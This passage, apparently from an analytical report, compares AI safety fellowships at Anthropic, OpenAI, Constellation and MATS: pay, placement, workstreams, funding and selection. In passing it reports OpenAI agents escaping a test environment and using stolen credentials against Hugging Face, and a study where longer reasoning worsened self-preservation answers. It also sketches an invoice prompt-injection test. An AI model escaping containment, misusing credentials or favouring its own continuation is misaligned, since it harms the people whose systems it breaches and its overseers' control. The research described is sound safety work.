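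If 120 of the 200 belonged to past cohorts, a 35% conversion rate would mean 42 hires. The 120 is illustrative, since Anthropic has not published the real number, but even 42 hires would exceed the 40 technical safety staff that the September 2025 count gave for the whole company.

The fall in the share of fellows with papers, from over 80% to over 65%, is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The higher figure covers the small first cohort and refers to fellows who "produced papers", which could include papers not yet published. The lower figure refers to published work and may include fellows who were still working on their projects. The programme may also have become less productive as it grew, but these figures can't show whether it did.

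### What happens to the others

If a little over a third of past fellows joined Anthropic, up to two thirds did something else. Anthropic writes that it has supported "many more fellows" to work full-time on safety at other organisations. This could mean that more fellows went to those organisations than joined Anthropic, or just that many others went there. Anthropic doesn't give a number or name the employers.

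The placement rate is therefore unknown. It must be above 35%, because all the fellows in that figure went into safety work at Anthropic. It could be 90% if almost everyone else found a safety job, or not much above 35% if most of them returned to their old careers. Anthropic also does not publish how many fellows turned down an offer, or how many wanted one and did not get it. The 35% figure does not distinguish between someone who turned Anthropic down to start a nonprofit and someone who gave up on safety research after failing to get a job there.

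Anthropic could probably supply much of this missing information, since the programme lead's duties included tracking the fellows' progress and the programme's results, and helping to place successful fellows at Anthropic and other safety organisations. The company would need to publish only how many people took part in each past cohort, how many received offers, and how many went on to safety work at Anthropic or elsewhere.

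## How Anthropic extended the model to capabilities work and senior people

Until early 2026, the Anthropic Fellows Program was for safety and security research. In January Anthropic still described the programme's purpose much as it had at the launch, but by April it said more broadly that the programme was meant to "foster AI research and engineering talent". Anthropic said the safety programme had done well and was now being expanded across the company's teams. In the autumn it added two better-paid programmes for people further along in their careers, the Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship and the Anthropic Residency.

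In January, Anthropic wanted fellows who hoped to reduce catastrophic risks and move into full-time safety research. From April, it asked all applicants to care about making AI safe and beneficial, and to be keen on "empirical AI research" in general. It now treated concern about catastrophic risks as an extra sign of a good fit, and only for safety fellows.

### Five workstreams

Applicants could now state preferences among five workstreams: safety, security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Anthropic still considered each candidate for every workstream by default, so it could offer a reinforcement learning place to someone who had applied mainly to do safety research.

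The systems workstream is for engineers. One suggested project is to simulate a specialised AI chip on an ordinary processor, which would let people test software without occupying the chip. Other fellows might build computing infrastructure for their colleagues' projects or produce synthetic training data. This work could speed up safety experiments, but most of it would be just as useful for building more capable models.

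Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the better attempts. An environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring them. An accountant could build one by collecting a thousand tax problems and writing a program to check Claude's answers. Training Claude in this environment is capabilities work, because it should make Claude better at tax. The accountant could also reward Claude for admitting when it lacks the information to finish a return, which is closer to safety research. Anthropic's list of projects for these fellows includes both environments that improve Claude in the fellow's own area of expertise and environments for "safety-related tasks".

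The economics and policy workstream doesn't fit neatly under either safety or capabilities. In May Anthropic (2026) suggested studying AI's effects on the labour market, and whether better models help attackers more than defenders in cybersecurity and biology. Another project, which many safety researchers would consider part of their own field, would look for early signs of recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable successors). Anthropic wanted fellows who could take direction and did not need to pursue their own research agenda, so the workstream may suit a recent graduate better than an established economist.

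In the 2026 cohorts, all these workstreams offered the same basic stipend and computing budget, so applicants had no financial reason to prefer capabilities work. Anthropic also still preferred open models and public results in every workstream.

### Are the applications separate now?

In the spring, applicants to all five workstreams used Constellation's form. By July, Anthropic had decided that Constellation would support safety and security fellows, while "fellows on capabilities-focused projects are supported directly by Anthropic". Everyone still used the same form, but Anthropic wrote that it was working to separate the applications in future rounds.

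Anthropic has at least partly separated the economics and policy workstream from the rest of the fellowship. For January 2027, it takes applications for that workstream on a separate page and offers those fellows a shared workspace in San Francisco, whereas earlier listings offered Berkeley or London. Its main call for the January cohort names only safety and security topics. But on 1 September, the University of Southern California's engineering school was still advertising all five tracks to its students as one programme (USC Viterbi, 2026).

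It is less clear what has happened to the reinforcement learning and machine learning systems workstreams, the two closest to capabilities research. The reinforcement learning listing for the September cohort still sent applicants to Constellation, and Anthropic does not seem to have announced a separate application form since.

A complete separation would help applicants who want to do only safety research, because Anthropic would no longer consider them for capabilities projects by default. It could also affect where fellows go next. A safety fellow at Constellation meets researchers from other organisations and may hear about jobs at those organisations. A capabilities fellow supported directly by Anthropic will probably meet fewer outside researchers.

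### The argument over two papers

To separate the applications, Anthropic has to decide which projects are safety research. People already disagreed about this in August 2025, when the whole programme was still labelled as safety. Evan Hubinger wrote a post encouraging people to apply, and a commenter whom others called Joseph replied that two papers from the previous round were not about AI safety. Joseph advised applicants to make sure they would not end up on such a project.

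One was "Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute", a study of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. More reasoning usually helps, but on some problems, including simple counting questions with distracting details added, the models did worse the longer they reasoned. In a test of self-preservation, longer reasoning also made the answers of at least one model more worrying. Joseph accepted that this part concerned safety but objected that most of the paper did not.

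The other paper, "Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models", introduced a way to train a model on tasks without supplying the right answers. The model labels the examples itself. The method searches for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each one from the others, then trains the model on that set. In the authors' tests, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. Joseph thought few topics a fellow could choose would improve capabilities more, and pointed out that the authors wrote that their method could improve the training of frontier models.

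Joseph had heard two arguments for calling this paper safety research. One was that its method made models more truthful, helpful and harmless. The paper measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and a model can do well on it just by knowing more. For helpfulness and harmlessness it used Alpaca, a collection of mostly innocent requests, such as designing a sudoku puzzle. Joseph's criticism is convincing here, because a model that rarely gets harmful requests has little chance to show that it would refuse them.

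The other argument was that the method is a form of scalable oversight, because it could train a model on tasks too hard for people to judge. Joseph replied that many different sets of values are internally consistent, so a method that rewards consistency need not pass on the values people want. A later commenter argued that people can label easy tasks reliably but make mistakes on hard ones, and that a model trained on those mistakes may learn to exploit them. The method could instead produce honest answers to hard questions without human labels, if honest behaviour is the most natural extension of what the model learned on the easy tasks and the method finds that extension. The commenter called both assumptions "sketchy" but found the overall argument fairly plausible. Benchmark scores like those in the paper can't settle this, because they don't show how a model would behave on tasks people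 can't check.

A commenter called Thomas defended the programme as a whole without directly contesting Joseph's classification. Thomas didn't mind if about a sixth of the projects ended up mainly outside safety and another sixth served both safety and capabilities. Thomas argued that research depends on a few big successes and often ends up somewhere other than where it started. Thomas also estimated that the world invests about 30 times more in capabilities than in safety, so a little extra capabilities work from fellows would make hardly any difference. Thomas would have felt differently during a ban on capabilities research.

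Thomas also defended the inverse scaling paper as part of a years-long effort that began at FAR AI, a safety research organisation. He argued that fellows who had spent months on the work could hardly be expected to publish nothing because some of their findings were about something else. This is a good reason to publish the paper, but a weaker one for counting it as safety research. The fractions are also rough, since they appear to come from only six papers, and reclassifying one would change the share by 17 percentage points.

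Joseph still thought applicants deserved to know the odds, since a fellow might otherwise unexpectedly have to decide whether to refuse a project. Joseph also called the case a central example of "safetywashing", or branding capabilities research as safety research, and later added that the researchers need not have done this on purpose.

People also argued about the word itself. One commenter said it could also mean a company advertising safety for its public image while doing little real safety work, or researchers promoting a safety benchmark that mostly measures general ability. The commenter thought neither definition fit the programme, because most of its papers were aimed at safety and the mentors cared about it. But the commenter also listed TruthfulQA as an example of such a benchmark, which supports part of Joseph's complaint about the elicitation paper.

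Another defender, who knew several of the people involved, took "safetywashing" as an attack on their motives and suggested the term "bad safety research" instead. Habryka, one of the critics, compared safety researchers at AI companies with scientists at a tobacco company who study cigarette safety. Habryka argued that outsiders should treat a lab's safety research with some suspicion because billions of dollars depend on more capable AI. People can follow such incentives without noticing, so the charge of safetywashing doesn't imply that anyone schemed. The defender thought the comparison failed because lab safety researchers often come from a community that worried about AI before they joined a lab. Habryka replied that most Anthropic fellows had not spent years in that community.

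The defender was thinking mainly of the supervisors and conceded that junior people who want a job may not stand up to an experienced mentor. Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, and the company asks for fellows interested in working there. A fellow who doubts that a project is about safety therefore has a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic does at least warn applicants to the 2026 workstreams that some places are for other kinds of research.

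### The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship

In October 2026 Anthropic invited experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law to apply for a four-month fellowship. It pays between $100,000 and $167,000 for the four months, according to the job listing, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*. Applicants must have a doctorate, be finishing one, or have equivalent research experience. They must also use Claude and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in their daily work already.

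Anthropic wants help with questions that have no single checkable answer. Fellows will look for important open problems in their fields and try to make progress on them with Claude. They will also design tests and reinforcement learning environments. A philosopher might write hard cases in ethics, while a policy scholar might draft cost-benefit problems and a guide for marking the answers.

The marking guide makes such training possible. No program can directly check whether a regulation is wise, but an expert can list what a good analysis should contain, such as who bears the costs and which estimates are shaky. A grader can then score Claude's answers against the list. The fellow's material serves as a test if Anthropic uses the scores only to find weaknesses, and as training if it rewards Claude for higher scores.

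That makes this fellowship at least as hard to classify as the elicitation paper. Better legal or economic reasoning makes Claude more capable, so most of the suggested projects look like capabilities work. Anthropic argues that AI could become a real partner on hard questions, including those in AI safety. A model that reasons well about ethics might also behave better, but a model can give excellent answers about ethics and still act badly.

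The fellowship's dates should suit academics. It runs from 12 January to 8 May 2027, roughly an American spring term, so a professor could take leave and be back for the summer. *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic* (Crawford, 2026), a post on a blog for legal academics, called it "a four-month paid gig". Anthropic lists interest in a permanent job among its requirements for ordinary fellows but not for these, and it doesn't ask these fellows for a paper either. A law professor could therefore return to teaching with useful experience but no publication, while Anthropic kept the tests and environments.

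### The Anthropic Residency

The Residency is for people who have already led ambitious technical work. Anthropic's examples are professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and staff-level engineers (a senior grade at many technology firms). Applicants don't need a background in machine learning. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, and pay the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or about $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks. Applications closed on 22 November 2026.

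Anthropic thinks that as AI models improve, a researcher's most valuable skill is increasingly the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing. Senior people in other sciences often have this ability already. The Residency gives them time to study machine learning, with talks and regular one-to-one meetings with a mentor. Residents have limited freedom to frame an agenda at first, since they work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined.

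Anthropic presents the Residency as a route into work on making AI safe and beneficial, and the potential mentors include Hubinger and the leaders of two other alignment teams. But the work may extend further, since Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), an automatic extract from the UK listing, includes machine learning systems and reinforcement learning among the teams. The extract may contain errors, but it matches how Anthropic widened the ordinary fellowship.

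In a listing for an earlier residency, Anthropic asked applicants to be open to a full-time role if it seemed like a good fit. This time Anthropic aims for every resident to be able to continue in AI research, "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere". That goal covers AI research in general, including capabilities work at another company.

### What the new terms mean for leaving or staying

| | Safety fellowship | Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | Residency |
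|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | 4 months | 6 weeks, 3 months or 6 months |
| Approximate weekly pay | $3,850 | $6,000–$10,000 | $6,700–$9,600 |
| Main requirement | Strong technical skills, including Python | Doctorate or equivalent research experience | Record of leading technical work |
| Models and tools | Mostly open models and public interfaces | Frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tools | Frontier models |
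| Location | Berkeley, London or remote | San Francisco by default | San Francisco preferred |

The higher pay makes it easier for senior people to try AI research, especially those with a mortgage or a large salary to give up. It may also make working in the independent field look like a big step down afterwards. A professor on leave can return to their post, but a founder who has sold a company has to choose from the offers available.

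Greater access improves the research a newcomer can do, but it can also tie the work to Anthropic. A conceptual reasoning fellow who has built tests with Anthropic's internal tools may have to rebuild those tests after leaving, unlike a safety fellow who has worked on open models. Anthropic does not specify whether "frontier models" includes unreleased ones. If it does, residents would gain experience that few outside organisations could offer, which would give them a reason to stay at Anthropic, where they could use it.

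Location probably matters most for people with families. Most full-time research jobs at Anthropic require a move to San Francisco, so a resident who has already moved there has dealt with one of the main obstacles to accepting an offer. Residents can work remotely, particularly on shorter residencies, and a six-week placement may not disrupt someone's life much. The conceptual reasoning fellowship has stricter rules. Fellows must have permission to work in the US, and Anthropic allows remote work only within the country and in certain circumstances.

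Senior people who leave could do more for the independent field than most new researchers, because they can supervise others. If Anthropic hired a physics professor who would otherwise have returned to a university after six months, doctoral students hoping to work on AI safety there would have to find a supervisor elsewhere.

### How many places are for safety?

Anthropic does not appear to have published how many fellows are in each workstream or how many people it will take for the two new programmes. Its total of more than 200 participants covers the whole programme. The expanded workstreams began with the July 2026 cohort, so most earlier fellows must have joined for safety or security research.

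Anthropic's lists of potential mentors give a rough idea of the current balance between workstreams. Its 2026 listings named thirteen for safety, five for economics and policy, and nine for the two workstreams closest to capabilities (seven for reinforcement learning and two for machine learning systems). The lists leave out security, and they don't show how many fellows each workstream takes, since one mentor may take several and another none. Some reinforcement learning projects are also about safety.

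Anthropic quotes reinforcement learning applicants the same job offer rate as safety applicants, 25–50%, but it was already quoting that range three months before the first cohort with a reinforcement learning workstream began. The range therefore reflects the experience of safety and security fellows and is no guide to the chances of an offer in the newer capabilities workstreams, which could be quite different.

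## OpenAI's Safety Fellowship and its host, Constellation

Anthropic had been taking fellows for about a year when OpenAI announced a similar programme. On 6 April, OpenAI (2026) invited outside researchers, engineers and practitioners to apply for the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows work full-time with mentors from OpenAI, which the Fast Grants of 2023 did not provide. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).

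Scholars World, a Nigerian scholarship site, reposted the detailed terms. OpenAI pays fellows a stipend of $3,850 a week, or nearly $81,000 over the 21 weeks, and up to about $15,000 a month for computing. Both rates match Anthropic's. Applicants need to code well in Python but don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning.

OpenAI also helps fellows get American exchange or student visas, whereas Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for its fellows. An engineer in Brazil without permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada could apply to OpenAI's programme but not to Anthropic's. But applications closed on 3 May and OpenAI promised an answer by 25 July, which left successful applicants only about seven weeks to get a visa and move.

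The priority areas include safety evaluation, robustness, ethics, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. In 2023, OpenAI had asked first for research on supervising systems much more capable than people. The new list is closer to problems in products already on sale, although OpenAI wants work relevant to both existing and future systems. OpenAI also invited social scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction, two groups that often struggle to find mentors in AI safety. It did not say in its announcement whether mentors or fellows propose the projects.

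### What fellows can study without internal access

OpenAI gives fellows API credits, which let them use its models through the same interface as paying customers. Fellows can also work with open models, but they have no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

Fellows can do a lot of safety research on these terms. For example, a fellow could test whether an AI agent can be trusted to pay a company's bills by setting up a fake inbox, hiding an instruction in one invoice to send the money to a different account, and counting how often the agent obeys. A second model could read the agent's log and try to spot the fraud. Repeating the test with several models would give other researchers a benchmark they could use, and none of this work requires anything secret.

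Open models allow more invasive experiments. A fellow can retrain one to be deceptive, then examine its internal activity for signs of the deception. The findings might not hold for OpenAI's own models, however, and the fellow could not check, because that would require the models' weights. The fellow also could not find out when an unwanted behavior first appeared during an OpenAI model's training, because that would require copies of the model saved at different stages.

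Fellows can do only some research on severe misuse, because a researcher who repeatedly asks a model for help with a dangerous virus may set off the same safeguards as a real attacker. OpenAI promised fellows "other resources as appropriate", which might include exemptions from these safeguards, but it did not give details.

Fellows can't see OpenAI's internal records, which limits what they can learn about incidents like the one in July 2026. Some of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment that month and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. A fellow could build a similar test with fake credentials and see whether the public models try to use them, but would need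 the internal records to find out why the real agents escaped and why nobody stopped them sooner.

### The timing of the announcement

OpenAI described the pilot as a way to "support independent safety and alignment research and develop the next generation of talent". The Next Web reported that OpenAI announced it on social media hours after the New Yorker published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow and Marantz reported that OpenAI had closed its Superalignment team and a second safety team, and had dropped safety from the most significant activities listed in its tax filings. When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster), a company representative asked what they meant and added, "That's not, like, a thing."

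Farrow pointed out the timing on social media. OpenAI must already have been planning the fellowship, since it could not have arranged a host, mentors and dates in one morning. It could still have chosen the day of the announcement in response to the story, which it knew was coming because the journalists had been asking it questions, but there is no public evidence that it did.

A more serious criticism is that OpenAI was paying outsiders to study safety when it should have been rebuilding its own safety teams. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had disbanded another group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Fellows can't replace such a group because they stay for only five months, cannot examine an unreleased model, and have no say in whether OpenAI releases it.

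But OpenAI was still doing safety research itself. The mentors come from its "safety and alignment teams", according to the reposted terms, and the fellowship depends on those teams having enough senior people with time to supervise. The programme could therefore add to OpenAI's in-house work, depending on how much OpenAI spends on each, but the company has not published either figure.

### Mentors, jobs and two dismissals

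OpenAI does not seem to have published the number of fellows or their names. Scholars World lists sixteen potential mentors, but that number is a poor guide to the size of the cohort.

OpenAI doesn't state a link to hiring either. It was looking for people who were "excited to transition into full-time empirical AI safety research", without specifying an employer, while Anthropic asks for fellows interested in working at Anthropic. OpenAI's wording suits someone who plans to join a nonprofit better. OpenAI could still hire the best fellows, and mentors will know by February who they are. The cohort is still at work, so nobody can yet say how many fellows will finish a paper or where they will go.

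OpenAI fired two of the sixteen potential mentors, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, within a month of the programme's start. It said on 9 October that it had fired them and a third safety researcher, Mikita Balesni, who is not on the mentor list. According to Chan, the company accused the three of violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

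It is unclear whether Korbak or Wang had taken on any fellows. If they had, those fellows would have needed new supervisors early in their projects. University students can also lose a supervisor, but a delay of a few weeks matters more in a five-month fellowship. Fellows may also have drawn conclusions about how freely OpenAI's safety staff can talk to outsiders. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about the firings would discourage open disagreement there.

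### What Constellation is and who pays for it

OpenAI's fellows can work remotely or from Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that also hosts Anthropic's safety fellows. A nonprofit, the Constellation Institute, runs the centre, which began as a project of Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. In June 2023, people from about 20 organisations used the office. They included some staff of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder that recommended a $3 million grant for Constellation that month.

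Constellation wants to prevent catastrophes such as humanity losing control to AI, mass deaths, and authoritarian governments becoming permanently entrenched. It does this mainly by placing people in influential jobs, helping founders start organisations, helping existing organisations grow, and bringing researchers together.

Most of Constellation's known funding comes from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The second grant was $3.2 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation general support*. In June 2024 the funder recommended another $16.75 million for running costs, research, workshops, residencies and fellowships, according to Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses*. The three grants total almost $23 million. Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax filings,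 puts its total revenue at $18.6 million for 2023 and 2024 combined. These totals need not match, since a funder may pay a grant over several years and the first grant may have gone through Redwood. They suggest that Constellation could not have grown as it did without Open Philanthropy.

Neither Constellation nor the labs seem to have published what the labs pay for its services, which include much more than desk space. Constellation helps with Anthropic's admissions, and OpenAI directed its own applicants' questions to a Constellation address. One Constellation team supports both companies' fellows and those in Constellation's own programme, the Astra Fellowship.

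### The Astra Fellowship

Constellation launched Astra in the winter of 2023–24 for people who want to move into AI safety full-time or found an organisation. The first fellows spent two to three months on a project with an adviser, and Open Philanthropy contributed $617,000 to support them, according to its *AI Safety Support Astra Fellowship*. The programme now lasts five months, and the current cohort's dates overlap almost exactly with those of OpenAI's.

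| | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Astra Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Current cohort | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | September 2026 to February 2027 |
| Stipend | $3,850 a week (about $16,700 a month) | $8,400 a month |
| Computing budget | Up to about $15,000 a month | Up to $15,000 a month for technical fellows |
| Mentors | OpenAI staff | Mostly staff of nonprofits, think tanks and Coefficient Giving |
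| Location | Berkeley preferred, remote possible | Berkeley, or London for fellows based in the UK; remote only in rare cases |
| Advertised help afterwards | None | Finding a job or founding an organisation |

Astra pays about half as much as OpenAI's fellowship, a difference of nearly $39,000 over five months, but it gives fellows more help with what they do afterward.

Astra has two streams. Fellows in the technical stream, which Constellation calls empirical, run experiments on topics such as alignment and model evaluation. Host organisations pitch projects to them, and each fellow settles on one with a mentor, much as at Anthropic. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, earlier fellows produced an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model. The other stream covers strategy and governance. Most of its fellows work on a mentor's priorities, but Constellation's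 *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* also describes a few places, with a high bar for admission, for people who have their own research question, such as how to prevent AI from concentrating power in a few hands.

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists eleven mentors for the technical stream. Five work at Redwood and three at other organisations outside the labs. The other three are Korbak and Wang, whom the page still lists as OpenAI staff, and Joe Benton of Anthropic. According to a note, these three take part through their own companies' fellowships, so someone who wants a mentor from OpenAI or Anthropic seems to need a place in that company's programme. This is a change from the January 2026 cohort, for which Astra advertised mentors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

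None of the 34 mentors in the strategy stream works at a frontier lab, but 13 work at Coefficient Giving, which has provided most of Constellation's known funding. A mentor from Coefficient Giving can help a fellow who hopes to start a nonprofit, because the mentor knows what a convincing grant proposal looks like. Having such a mentor could also make the fellow reluctant to criticise the funder's priorities.

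According to Constellation, over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. This figure includes people who joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with those who joined nonprofits and government institutes. Constellation does not break the figure down by type of employer, and it gives no rate for later cohorts.

The former fellows Constellation quotes from the first cohorts all went to work outside the labs. Michael Chen joined METR's policy team straight after the fellowship, and Martin Soto works at the UK AI Security Institute. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, where they began writing the scenario that became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how advanced AI might develop. They then co-founded the AI Futures Project. Aryan Bhatt joined Redwood and now runs a team there. Constellation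 chose these examples, so they may not be typical. But Lifland, Dean and Bhatt are now Astra mentors, which means the programme has helped with the shortage of supervisors as well as researchers.

### One host for several programmes

Fellows at Constellation can have lunch with researchers from Redwood or attend a seminar on AI policy, whereas in OpenAI's own offices they would mostly meet people from OpenAI. Constellation counts more than 300 visitors a week. It also runs a visiting fellowship that brings in researchers from universities, governments and think tanks for three to six months, according to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*. Fellows who do not get or want a job offer from OpenAI will already know people at other organisations. Those contacts would have been especially useful to any fellow whose mentor OpenAI fired in October.

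Remote fellows miss most of this. It is also unclear how much of Constellation's career support is open to the labs' fellows, since Constellation advertises its placement service for Astra.

The labs benefit from the shared office too. Their staff can get to know Astra fellows, and promising fellows may leave for a lab. People at Constellation can also influence lab researchers. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who has mentored fellows, told Constellation that conversations there were "an essential part" of how he formed his views on the dangers of AI and on which safety research matters most. Marks meant this as praise, and labs benefit when their researchers listen to outsiders. But when newcomers to three programmes form their views in the same building, they may all neglect the same questions. OpenAI's call for social scientists and privacy specialists could reduce this risk if enough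 of them were admitted and chose to work in Berkeley.

Constellation's part in admissions is harder to defend. Larkin cites an estimate that the Anthropic Fellows Program accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. People reasonably respond to such odds by applying to several programmes, but this helps less if the programmes judge applicants in the same way. For example, if three programmes each accepted 5% of applicants, someone who applied to all three would have about a 14% chance of at least one place if the decisions were unrelated, but only a 5% chance if all three always picked the same people.

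The real programmes fall somewhere in between. All three test technical applicants' coding, so a slow programmer might fail three times for the same reason. The later stages differ more. OpenAI's potential mentors interview candidates live, and Anthropic's staff discuss research ideas with them. Constellation has not said whether it shares test results or interview notes between programmes. Sharing them would save applicants from repeating tests, but one poor performance could then lead all three programmes to reject an applicant.

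Referees may matter even more. Astra does not require experience in AI safety, but Constellation encourages applicants to name a referee from its own network if they can. Staff can interpret praise more reliably when they know the person giving it. But a good engineer in Nairobi or Warsaw probably doesn't know anyone in that network, and meeting such people is one of the main reasons to apply.

Constellation's staff also come from a small circle. Henry Sleight, who now handles special projects there, was an Astra fellow under the Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez and built up the London branch of MATS, where he worked closely with its Anthropic mentors. Someone with that history knows what mentors want and can run a programme well, but he and his colleagues may also find it easiest to recognise talent in people who resemble earlier fellows.

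Micah Carroll, one of the sixteen mentors on OpenAI's list, is also listed in MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*. MATS takes its own applications, so applicants can reach at least one of these mentors without going through Constellation.

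## MATS: lab researchers as mentors in a nonprofit programme

MATS relies on researchers from other organisations, including all three frontier labs, to mentor its fellows. It does almost everything else itself, including recruiting, housing and feeding the fellows. It also gives most of them a research manager, who helps keep the project on course between meetings with the mentor.

Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang started MATS in the winter of 2021–22 as a pilot for about five people. Participants were nominated from an introductory course on AI safety, with no open applications. One of them, Ryan Kidd, later joined the staff and has helped to run MATS since 2022. Kidd described the pilot in January 2026 on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The interview was friendly, since the host has donated to MATS, which sponsors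 the podcast.

By that January, 446 people had been MATS fellows. In August, MATS reported a total of more than 630, about three times the number who have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. In September, MATS went from two cohorts a year to three.

### Pay and terms

The first autumn cohort ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026. MATS advertised a stipend of $5,000 a month for fellows and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. The stipend comes to about $11,500 over the ten weeks, while Anthropic pays its safety fellows $38,500 for the same period. MATS also covers housing, meals and travel, which makes up part of the difference, particularly in Berkeley.

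For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS has lengthened the programme to 12 weeks, raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and doubled the maximum computing budget for technical fellows to $16,000 a month. Most fellows may not need that much, since Kidd said in January that most spent far less than the $12,000 then available for the whole programme.

Low pay does not seem to have put off the people who joined. In a 2024 survey, 30% of alumni told MATS they would have taken part without a stipend. But the survey covered only people who had accepted a place, so it can't show how many engineers with a mortgage or children decided not to apply.

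Neither MATS nor the labs employ the fellows. Kidd explained that fellows receive grants from a third party. MATS supports J-1 exchange visas for fellows who come to the US, so an engineer excluded by Anthropic's visa rules could still work with an Anthropic mentor in Berkeley.

After the main programme, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to Kidd, about 75% of fellows continue into one. Many need the extra time because ten or twelve weeks is enough to get a first result but often not enough to turn it into a paper.

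### Philanthropists pay, and labs lend their staff

MATS received about $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025, up from about $6.2 million the year before. About 96% of the 2025 money came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, a foundation that Coefficient Giving advises. Coefficient Giving is also Constellation's main known funder, so a change in its priorities could hurt both of the nonprofits that bring lab researchers and newcomers together in Berkeley.

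None of the cash in those two years came from a frontier lab. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists the labs only as donors of credits and free access to their products. Anthropic gave credits worth $35,000 in 2024, Google gave credits worth $100,000 in 2025, and OpenAI gave access to ChatGPT and its coding tool worth $120,000 in 2026. Together, these gifts equal little more than 1% of the cash MATS received in 2025.

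The labs contribute far more in staff time. A fellow can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, plus messages in between, and a mentor with several fellows may spend most of a working day on them each week. MATS does not seem to pay for this time. In *MATS mentor selection*, Filan thanked the many people who had "volunteered to give their time".

### Who the mentors are

MATS groups its mentors into streams, each with one or more mentors and a shared research agenda. People apply to streams much as they might apply to doctoral supervisors.

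The share of mentors who come from labs is hard to determine because MATS lists most of the current streams by name without giving an employer. For winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 34 streams in the track for experimental work on AI models, and only one, Anthropic's, is named after a frontier lab. Counting streams greatly understates the labs' role, though, because MATS's *Anthropic* names eleven mentors in that stream. Other lab researchers, such as Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, have streams under their own names.

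Organisations outside the labs are well represented too. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each have two streams in the same track, and Redwood has one. Fellows can spend the winter with Anthropic's staff or with one of their sharper critics, Oliver Habryka, who mentors in two of the other tracks and has compared safety researchers at AI companies with scientists at a tobacco company.

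The list also includes Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI fired in October. Researchers who leave a lab usually have to stop mentoring in that lab's fellowship, but they can continue mentoring at MATS if they and MATS both want that.

More people want to mentor than MATS can accommodate. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked MATS for 223 fellows, but it expected to take about 80. To choose among the mentors, MATS surveys a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organisations, and gives more places to those they rate highly. It also reserves some places for neglected kinds of research, because Kidd thinks the committee may be biased.

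In January, Kidd gave a rough breakdown of the cohort then under way. About 27% worked on evaluations (tests of what models can do and tend to do), 26% on interpretability, and 18% on oversight and control. Another 12% worked on the theory of how AI agents behave and cooperate, 10% on governance and 9% on security. The three largest groups overlap heavily with what the labs study, but MATS also has room for topics that aren't on the labs' lists. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, one mentor offered mathematical and philosophical work on when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and wanted fellows skilled in both subjects.

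### Choosing 120 people from 2,200

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. Each stream had previously reviewed its own applicants, but for this cohort MATS reviewed them centrally first. MATS has published how the process worked.

1. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation and chose the research tracks that interested them. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
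2. A language model then graded the remaining applications against written rubrics, and about 600 people with the highest scores went through.
3. Those 600 applied to particular streams. The mentors ranked their applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers, with a waiting list for people lower down.

About 5.5% of all applicants received an offer, compared with one in five of those who reached the mentors. The language model's grades mattered a great deal because nearly three quarters of applicants never reached that stage.

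For experimental research, MATS combined the grades into one score:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical grade came from machine learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. MATS multiplied the research grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.60 if it was distant.

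The multiplier can easily decide the outcome. Here are two invented applicants, with each grade out of 100.

| | Physicist | Machine learning student |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 90 | 70 |
| Relevance of experience | Distant (× 0.60) | Direct (× 1.0) |
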